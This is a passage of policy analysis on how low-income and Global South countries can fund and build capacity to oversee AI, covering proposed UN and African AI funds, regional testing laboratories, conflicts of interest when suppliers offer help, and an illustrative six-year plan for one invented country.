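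Civil society groups at Britain's AI safety summit that November made a similar argument. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they wanted regulation to put well-established harms first, including those from software that sets workers' pay, automated decisions on social benefits, and biometrics in migration and schools. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, want the meaning of AI safety to include social, political and economic effects.

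Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher who founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, and his colleagues argued in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) that frontier AI systems could do great harm in countries that did not help build them. Southern governments, they argued, should not wait until the danger is obvious to try to influence how others govern these systems, because by then other governments will already have made the rules.

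Some Southern officials have joined the discussion on those terms. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, stressed the need for lasting institutions during a session on coordinating frontier AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, treats election deepfakes, job losses and dependence on foreign data companies as safety issues, and proposes an African AI safety institute. In his Barbados Today column *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), Robert Chase wrote that he pays attention when developers say their systems need safeguards, but that his own thoughts are on local matters.

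The two sides have least reason to disagree about cybersecurity. The attacks on Indian lenders are already causing harm, and more capable AI makes them worse. A response team, tested backups and staff who install fixes promptly will help against ordinary criminals today and stronger AI tools next year. A government can fund these measures without taking a view on superhuman AI. Backups would have helped Indonesia in 2024, when ransomware disabled its national data centre.

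The disagreement is harder to avoid for dangers such as engineered diseases or loss of control over an AI system. Preventing these depends largely on a few developers and on the US and Chinese governments. A minister in Malawi can do little about them alone, but can order a review of welfare software. Most small countries therefore have good reason to assign most of their own staff to present harms and deal with frontier risk mainly through a regional bloc, though this doesn't show that frontier risk is small. Abungu's argument is strongest here, because people who can't prevent a disaster or protect themselves from it have the most to gain from rules that bind the developers and governments that can prevent it.

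Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN scientific panel's November brief recommended that countries consider narrower systems built for one task, or open models adapted to local needs, and concluded that they could then avoid many AI risks. This is good advice about the risks of a country's own AI use, but it doesn't protect against other people's use, since someone using AI can still steal customers' money from a bank that uses none.

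### Measuring losses, delays and access

Researchers could measure part of the unequal exposure cheaply. Many web servers disclose which version of PHP they run, so a team could scan 2,000 sites in each of 40 countries and record how many still lacked a security fix 7, 30 and 90 days after its release. If sites in low-income countries took months longer to install it, donors would have a strong case for paying for maintenance staff. But the gap could be small, because many African organisations rent space from foreign hosting companies that install fixes automatically. In that case, more of the risk would come from software that organisations run themselves.

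Central banks could require lenders to report every successful intrusion, the amount stolen, whether a fix was already available, and any sign that the attackers used AI. A finance ministry could compare those losses with the cost of wrongful refusals by welfare and credit software, which it would have to estimate by rechecking a random sample of cases. If losses from AI-assisted theft were much smaller than the cost of wrongful refusals, the case for addressing present administrative harms first would be much stronger. Loss records can't settle the argument over catastrophes, though, because the fact that a rare disaster hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about how likely it is.

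The Commission could survey foreign companies a year before the duties for high-risk AI systems begin and again a year after, and publish their compliance costs per system by company size. The survey should include companies that left the EU market, because otherwise it would miss those for which the cost was too high.

The US government and the AI companies hold most of the evidence on who was warned and when. Once the old encryption is out of use, they could publish when each government learned of the weaknesses, how much detail it got, and which banks and response teams had access to defensive models in the meantime. Southern governments would have good grounds to demand a formal place in the next disclosure if they learned months after Britain did. But if they learned at the same time and still switched encryption years later, engineers and money would help them more than earlier notice.

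## What fair support for regulatory capacity would involve

Engineers, inspectors and test sets cost money that many Southern governments don't have, so outsiders will probably pay for some of them. Outside money can also leave a ministry unable to check its software or switch suppliers. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) proposes four tests of whether the Global South takes part in the AI economy on fair terms. The same tests work for offers of help with oversight.

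### Four tests of fairness

Suppose a development bank offers a country $10 million to automate its welfare payments.

- Benefit allocation is about who gains. The ministry may save on staff and the supplier may win a long contract, while families get the same money no faster.
- Cost-bearance is about who pays, in money or otherwise. The grant may end after three years and leave the ministry with the licence fee. A family that the software wrongly refuses also bears a cost, though no budget records it.
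- Voice in standards is about who sets the rules the system must meet, including the error rate the ministry will accept.
- Capacity building is about what the country can do afterwards that it could not do before. If foreign consultants test the software and take their test data home, it can do very little.

The tests can conflict. An audit by a London firm may be free for the country, but it leaves nobody there who can repeat it. Training local auditors takes longer, and families live with the software's mistakes in the meantime. The bank could pay the London firm to do the first audit with a local team, and let the local team lead the second.

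Standards are probably the easiest of the four to overlook. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 discussion of AI diplomacy called them a "hidden power" in AI governance. Under World Trade Organization rules, members generally have to base their technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. A committee's definition of adequate human oversight can therefore end up in the law of a country that never attended its meetings. Each national standards body has one vote on the main international AI standards, but the experts who attend write the drafts. A small country may gain more from paying one engineer to comment on drafts for five years than from a seat at a summit.

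Effoduh and colleagues regard closing the gap in regulatory capacity as a duty of international cooperation rather than charity. They base this duty on the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 2(1) commits states to realise the covenant's rights progressively, partly through international assistance, and Article 15 covers everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has not. The covenant also doesn't specify how much a rich state owes, so although it gives poor countries a good argument for support, they cannot use it to enforce payment.

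The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) also rejects the idea of charity, but on the ground that the money is an investment in shared prosperity. It argues that neglected regions will become new markets. That reasoning supports spending on AI adoption better than spending on oversight, because a company that sells AI gains when a health ministry buys more of it and rarely gains when an inspector stops the ministry from using a faulty system. Funders who help for profit will therefore tend to fund inspectors last.

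### The UN panel's brief on capacity

The UN's scientific panel has a mandate to help improve capacity-building as well as assess research, according to the South Centre (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that in July 2026 the panel warned that poorer countries might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Its 22 November brief focuses more on remedies. Xinhua reports that a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own, and that the panel wants the choice to depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities.

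These routes also differ in how easy they make oversight. A ministry that uses a model on a supplier's servers needs little equipment, but the supplier can update the model at any time, so earlier test results may no longer hold. An open model on the ministry's own computers changes only when the ministry changes it, but the ministry must install security fixes itself. If the ministry builds its own model, testers also have access to the training data, but the ministry is then both provider and deployer, so someone outside it should do the testing.

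The panel concluded that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Health questions written in Hausa, for example, could serve developers and testers in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. But a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Funders of language data should therefore pay for two collections, one open to developers and one that a testing body keeps secret.

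The panel's evidence seems stronger on using AI than on overseeing it. According to UNIN's summary of the brief, AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already delivered documented benefits, and countries have built capacity through training programmes, shared computing and local language resources. The panel also says that whether a country benefits depends partly on effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate and govern AI. According to Boechat, it advises testing models in local languages and dialects before public services use them. This is sensible because models perform much worse in many of these languages and dialects. However, examples of successful programmes don't show what would have happened without the programmes, so a government with $1 million to spend cannot use these examples to decide whether to hire inspectors or commission a test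 set.

### Five kinds of support

Governments can already get assessments and training, and two much larger funds are under discussion. Some regions could also share testers. The table shows how each option does on the four tests.

| Support | Who benefits | Who bears the cost | Voice in standards | Capacity left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI fund (UN proposal) | Mainly ministries and firms in countries with little AI | Voluntary donors; $3 billion sought | Recipients share a steering committee with donors and UN bodies | Skills, data and computing, with some training for regulators |
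| Africa AI Fund | Mainly African AI companies, researchers and users | Governments, investors and foundations; $60 billion sought | African governments set the aims, but investors may set terms | Computing, companies and research |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | Governments that want a plan | UNESCO and its donors | Based on principles that UNESCO's members adopted together | A diagnosis, but no inspectors |
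| Chinese training programmes | Officials who attend, and possibly Chinese suppliers | Mainly China | China largely sets the curriculum | Individual skills |
| Shared regional testing | Agencies in small states and the people they serve | Members, probably with donors | Members decide together | A permanent team, if members keep paying |

### The proposed global AI fund

Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Nine months later in Bridgetown, he still described the fund as a proposal (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The Secretary-General's 2025 report had suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion.

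The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. The fund would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 within two to four years by giving them a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. Most of the countries it would serve first are probably least developed, landlocked or small island states.

This scheme introduces redress late. The report expects tier 1 countries to be trying out AI in health, education and agriculture, but it first mentions accountability and access to effective remedies among the steps towards tier 3, when AI is already in wide use. Someone harmed by a tier 1 pilot could wait many years before there is anywhere to complain. The minimum package would usefully give regulators and legislators some of the knowledge they need to write rules, but it doesn't include a body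 to hear complaints. Guterres, in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, also wants guardrails that preserve human oversight, but he wants the fund to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and inclusive ecosystems.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion in one year from these donations alone would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, at the lower rate.

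The report's precedents include a charge on airline tickets, which has raised more than $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid since 2006, and universal service funds, which many countries use to pay for telephone and internet access in places that companies neglect. Both are better evidence for a tax than for a donation, because France and other governments imposed the ticket charge on passengers by law, and telecoms companies usually have to pay into the funds.

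Donor governments could also back bonds, as they did for the vaccine alliance Gavi with legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Selling the bonds to investors let Gavi spend much of the pledged money early. That suits a data centre, which needs most of its money at the start. An inspectorate needs roughly the same amount every year, so a regulator would benefit from the binding pledge rather than the bond.

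Shorter funding commitments are less dependable. The report recommends learning from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. But in 2025 the fund cut about $1.4 billion from grants it had already agreed to, because it could not count on donors to pay in full. A clinic can sometimes respond to a cut by delaying a purchase, but a regulator may lose a case if it loses its engineers halfway through the investigation.

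The safeguards on decision-making are fairly good on paper. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, an advisory group would hear from smaller donors and civil society "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. The report doesn't specify how many votes recipients would have on the steering committee. On the AIDS fund's board, a contested decision needs two thirds of the donor group and two thirds of the group that represents recipient countries and civil society. The AI fund could adopt the same rule to stop donors from outvoting recipient countries.

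Payment by results needs more care. The report's examples of milestones include a national AI strategy and a set number of trained professionals. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national strategy, so a fund that paid for strategies would get many of them quickly. Given the implementation gap, those strategies might do little for someone with a complaint. The share of complaints decided within 90 days would be a harder milestone to fake, provided that outsiders re-examined a random sample to check whether the decisions were sound.

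### Africa's $60 billion

The African Union's 2024 strategy gives member states a common direction on AI, but it came without enough money to carry it out. In April 2025, a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on governments, private investors and foundations. The United Nations report, written three months later, cites the fund as one of several promising announcements, but warns that many aspects of them were still preliminary and that several did not clearly identify a source of funds.

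The $60 billion target equals 100 to 171 years of current spending on AI in development, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard put at $350 million to $600 million a year. Most of the money would have to come from outside existing aid, and private investors are the obvious candidates.

Private investors can fund a data centre because customers will pay to use it. Labour inspectors earn investors no return, so oversight would depend on whatever part of the fund came as grants. If a tenth of the $60 billion did, and 5% of those grants went to oversight, Africa's 54 countries would share $300 million, or about $5.6 million each. That would be a large sum for a small regulator, but someone would have to reserve the 5% before companies and ministries that want computing power claimed it.

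An African fund would leave out poor countries elsewhere. The UN report estimates that even if the fund reached all 54 African states, recent funding announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states in other regions. Many of these are small islands with little chance of attracting investors.

### Assessments and training courses

UNESCO's readiness assessments are the least expensive help on the list. A local expert and a national team complete a long questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, skills, research and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have taken part. An assessment can show a new minister that nobody in government knows which AI systems the welfare agency uses. It does not test any of those systems, and the minister still needs a budget to act on the findings. UNESCO could learn more from the assessments by returning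 two years later and publishing which recommendations the government had carried out. UNESCO may soon find these follow-ups harder to afford, because the United States, which supplied about 8% of its budget, is due to leave at the end of December 2026.

In September 2024, China announced an action plan at the UN that promised developing countries ten AI training programmes by the end of 2025. It had sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building that July. A free course is useful to a government with nobody trained in AI, whoever offers it, but its value for oversight depends on what it teaches. Officials who learn to deploy a Chinese company's products also need to learn how to find faults in them.

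Western training raises the same question. The UN report praises a course by the German development agency GIZ in which officials practise drafting impact assessments and purchasing rules. It credits the course with more than 87% of graduates having "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure is hard to interpret, since one official cannot implement a national strategy, and several graduates from the same country could all claim the same one. It also lacks a comparison with similar countries that sent no officials to the course.

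Attendance says little about the number of people who end up overseeing AI. Suppose a donor trains $N$ officials, a share $s$ still work for the government a year later, and a share $q$ of those have a job in which they can demand records or reverse a decision. The donor has gained

$$N \times s \times q$$

overseers. With 100 trainees, 60% still in government and 40% of them in such jobs, that is 24 people. At $3,000 a place, each one cost $12,500. Raising $q$ may be the cheapest way to improve the result, because it mostly takes a change in job descriptions, though the officials' superiors may resist it.

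Southern institutions could do more of the teaching. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions for a UN-backed network on AI capacity-building, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They include Brazil, China, India and Kenya, as well as four of the least developed countries (Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal). A tester from Nairobi is more likely than one from Geneva to know what happens when software processes three spellings of the same surname. The network's value for oversight will depend on whether the nominated institutions include regulators and auditors as well as AI laboratories.

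### Sharing testers across a region

Countries in several regions already share regulators in other fields. In 2019, for example, African states adopted a treaty to create the African Medicines Agency. The treaty took effect in 2021 after 15 ratifications, but the agency did not have its first director general until 2025. A country that relied on a similar agency for AI could wait six years for its help.

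Two smaller arrangements started with less:

- In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing applications for new medicines together, in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. One regulator leads each assessment, another checks it, and all discuss the result. Each country then makes its own decision.
- In 2000 five small Caribbean states, including Grenada, set up a shared telecommunications authority, ECTEL. It provides technical expertise and recommends rules, while national commissions handle licences and deal with companies in each country.

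Both left the final decision to each country, which made it easier for governments to agree. They would need changes to work for AI. A tablet has the same ingredients in Lusaka and Harare, but a lending model may behave differently in each city because the customers, the records and the cut-off score differ. A regional team could test products that several countries buy and build test sets for languages spoken in more than one country, such as Swahili. Officials in each country would still have to check the local settings and hear complaints.

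The savings come from dividing fixed costs. Let $F$ be the yearly cost of a testing laboratory, $n$ the number of countries that share it, and $g$ what each spends on travel, meetings and delays. Sharing is cheaper than working alone if

$$\frac{F}{n} + g < F$$

If eight countries share a laboratory that costs $2 million a year, each pays $250,000 and saves money as long as coordination costs it less than $1.75 million a year. But most of the eight would never have built a laboratory alone, and might otherwise have spent the money on a dozen local inspectors at about $20,000 each. A share in the laboratory is the better purchase if a country already has a few inspectors who can act on the results, and a poor one if nobody there would read them.

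If one large member pays half the laboratory's budget, it can probably choose what the laboratory tests, whatever the voting rules. The members could limit this influence by capping any one contribution and letting each country choose at least one system to test each year.

### The share that goes to oversight

Brazil's national AI plan allocates less than 0.5% of its money to governance, even though the country has capable institutions. This figure slightly understates Brazil's spending on oversight, because the ordinary budget also funds its data protection authority. But the plan will increase the number of AI systems that need checking, and the authority's funding won't necessarily grow with them.

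The share spent on oversight makes a large difference to what an international fund could do. The UN report counts 92 vulnerable states. If the global fund raised $3 billion and spent Brazil's 0.5% on oversight, those states would split $15 million, or about $163,000 each over the life of the fund. At 5%, they would get about $1.6 million each.

A fund would first have to define oversight, or it could count almost any spending as oversight. Inspectors' salaries, independent audits, complaint offices and training for judges clearly qualify, but computing power for a ministry's chatbot does not. Some spending supports both oversight and automation. Data exchange between agencies, for example, helps reviewers correct mistakes and helps software make decisions. Funders could report such projects separately, so that a new database doesn't make the oversight budget look much larger than it is.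 Under the UN report's proposal, the fund would disclose its overall spending only "in the aggregate", which would hide how much went to oversight.

A fixed percentage is also crude. A crop-mapping project needs less checking than software that scores families, and a country with one risky system needs at least a small team even if its AI budget is tiny. Funders could combine a minimum, perhaps $200,000 a year per country, with a percentage that rises with a system's power over people. The five funding clauses that Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose would apply the same principle to individual grants.

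### When the helper sells AI

Some of the organisations most able to help governments with AI also want to sell it to them. For example, Chowdhury and Das write that a Google report explicitly guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the "cloud-first" policy it recommended directly benefits Google's cloud business. Citing the law and policy journal Just Security, they add that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

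There is a reasonable defence of Google's role. In December 2025 it announced grants of about the same total to five organisations for AI skills and online safety in Nigeria. If this is the money in question, it paid for training rather than drafting the strategy. Nigeria's government had also gathered more than 100 experts to work on the strategy in 2024, so Google was one of many contributors. Cloud services may also be the cheapest option for a ministry that cannot keep a data centre running. The UN panel, which has no commercial interest, likewise notes that a country can adapt a language model on rented computing power.

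The defence answers the suspicion that Google bought the strategy, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company can sincerely give advice that happens to suit it, and officials without their own engineers will find it hard to tell when the advice is wrong. Nigeria could have published every outside contribution to the text and asked someone with no cloud business to review the infrastructure chapter, both at very little cost.

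The $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation raises a different problem, dependence on one supplier, which worries Galdon Clavell and Magaard. Its defenders can say that clinics and schools get a capable model now instead of waiting for a public one. The foundation also works with other companies. In January 2026 it announced a $50 million programme with OpenAI for African clinics, starting in Rwanda, and it helps pay for the $60 million scheme in which local researchers evaluate AI health tools. But a particular clinic could still easily be tied to one company.

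An invented example shows how a gift can pay for itself. A company gives a ministry free use of its model for two years, and the ministry builds 20 services around it. A rival would charge $400,000 a year, but moving the services would cost $900,000. Over the next three years the ministry saves money by staying as long as the first company charges less than

$$400{,}000 + \frac{900{,}000}{3} = 700{,}000$$

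dollars a year. The company could therefore earn up to $900,000 more than its rival would. If the original agreement had required standard formats and the ministry's ownership of its data and test sets, moving might have cost $150,000, and the limit would have been $450,000 a year.

The UN's own proposals carry a similar risk. The Secretary-General's report suggests that companies could supply services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A government short of money may sensibly accept. But the report also proposes keeping commercial interests from dominating the fund, and a company that trains a country's officials on its own software gains influence even without a seat on any committee. Such deals are easiest to defend when the recipient can switch suppliers and someone other than the company pays for the evaluation.

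Governments that fund AI may be reluctant to pay for audits that could embarrass their own companies. Britain, Germany, China and the United States all have companies that sell AI or advice abroad. A pooled fund weakens the link between donor and supplier, provided that no donor can choose which systems the auditors examine.

### A staged plan for one country

The following plan is an illustration for an invented low-income country of 20 million people. The country has working courts, a small data protection office and welfare software from a foreign supplier. All the costs are assumptions.

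| Step | Years | Cost per year | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules and a public register | 1–6 | $200,000 | The register covers welfare and the police |
| One unit of 12 people | 2–6 | $800,000 | It has published two audits |
| Membership of a regional testing laboratory | 3–6 | $250,000 | A supplier has corrected a fault that the laboratory found |
| Wider law, with a complaints office | 5–6 | $1 million | |

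The six years cost $8.2 million. If the global fund spent 5% on oversight, each vulnerable state would get $1.6 million, enough for the first two years and about a third of the third year. Rwanda had raised 1.6% of its AI policy's cost in the year it adopted the policy, which is a reason to secure the money for each step before announcing it. Donors could cover most of the early costs, but the country should take over salaries before other costs, because a unit whose staff depend on a foreign grant can close when the grant ends.

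In the first year, the finance ministry would pay for an AI system only if the contract gave the state the right to test it, logs of its decisions, the state's data in a usable form when the contract ends, and notice of serious faults the supplier finds in other countries. The register would list what each system does, who supplies it, which data it uses, who can overrule it and where to complain. The police would have to list their systems but could keep the details of current investigations secret.

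Advocates of early law would object that a register gives nobody a right. A widow who loses her food ration can look up the software used in her case, but she can't make anyone reconsider. The government could meet part of this objection by ordering that no family loses a benefit until an official has checked the case. If the software recommends stopping payments to 20,000 families a year and each check takes 30 minutes, that is 10,000 hours of work, and the welfare ministry would have to pay about six full-time officials to do it. These officials would need authority to overrule the software, and planting a few errors each month would show whether they were catching any.

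The unit opens in the second year, inside the national audit office. Auditors there can already demand records from ministries and report to parliament, so the country doesn't have to create a new agency. At first the unit covers only the state and leaves private lenders to the data protection office. Those who would place the duty on builders and funders would object to making taxpayers in a poor country pay to find a foreign company's mistakes. To share the expense, the government could charge suppliers 2% of each contract. On $20 million of contracts a year, that would raise $400,000, half the unit's budget. Suppliers would pass some of the fee on in their prices. The fee should be the same whether or not the unit approves the system.

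Economists who worry about regulatory capture would object to the unit for a different reason, because a minister who wins over its head would silence the only people who understand the software. Publishing every audit by a fixed deadline and letting journalists and opposition members use the register would make such capture harder to hide.

Governments that put sovereignty first would worry about joining the regional laboratory, because its staff might want to see citizens' records. The laboratory can avoid seeing them by sending its tests to the ministry, which runs them on its own computers and returns only the totals. The national unit watches to make sure that nobody changes the results. Campaigners who share the concern about dependence would want to know who funds the laboratory, and would probably reject sponsorship by a company whose products it tests.

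In the fifth year, a wider law gives people a right to human review in private lending and hiring, and funds an office to enforce it. Advocates of early law would object that borrowers have waited four years for a right that a court could have enforced in the first, while lenders built their business around automated refusals. Defenders of the capacity-first view would oppose any fixed date until the unit has shown that it can finish an audit in months rather than years. One compromise is to pass the law in the first year with a starting date that only a public vote can delay. Members would then vote with access to the unit's published record of how many audits it had finished, how many faults suppliers had fixed, and how many families had got their payments back.
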